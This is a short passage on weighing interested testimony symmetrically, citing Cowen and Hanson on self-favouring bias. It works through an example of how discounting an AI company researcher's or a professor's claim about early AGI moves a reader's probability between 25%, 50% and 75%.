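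Anyone who discounts testimony for interest has to do so for both camps. This is difficult if, as Cowen and Hanson argue, people notice self-favouring more readily in others than in themselves. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance of early AGI. A company researcher tells her it is coming and a professor tells her it isn't, and each statement, taken at face value, would shift her odds by a factor of three. If she discounts both equally, they cancel out and she stays at 50%. If she dismisses the researcher's statement as a sales pitch and accepts the professor's, she falls to 25%. If she accepts the researcher's and dismisses the professor's as an attempt to protect his reputation, she rises to 75%.
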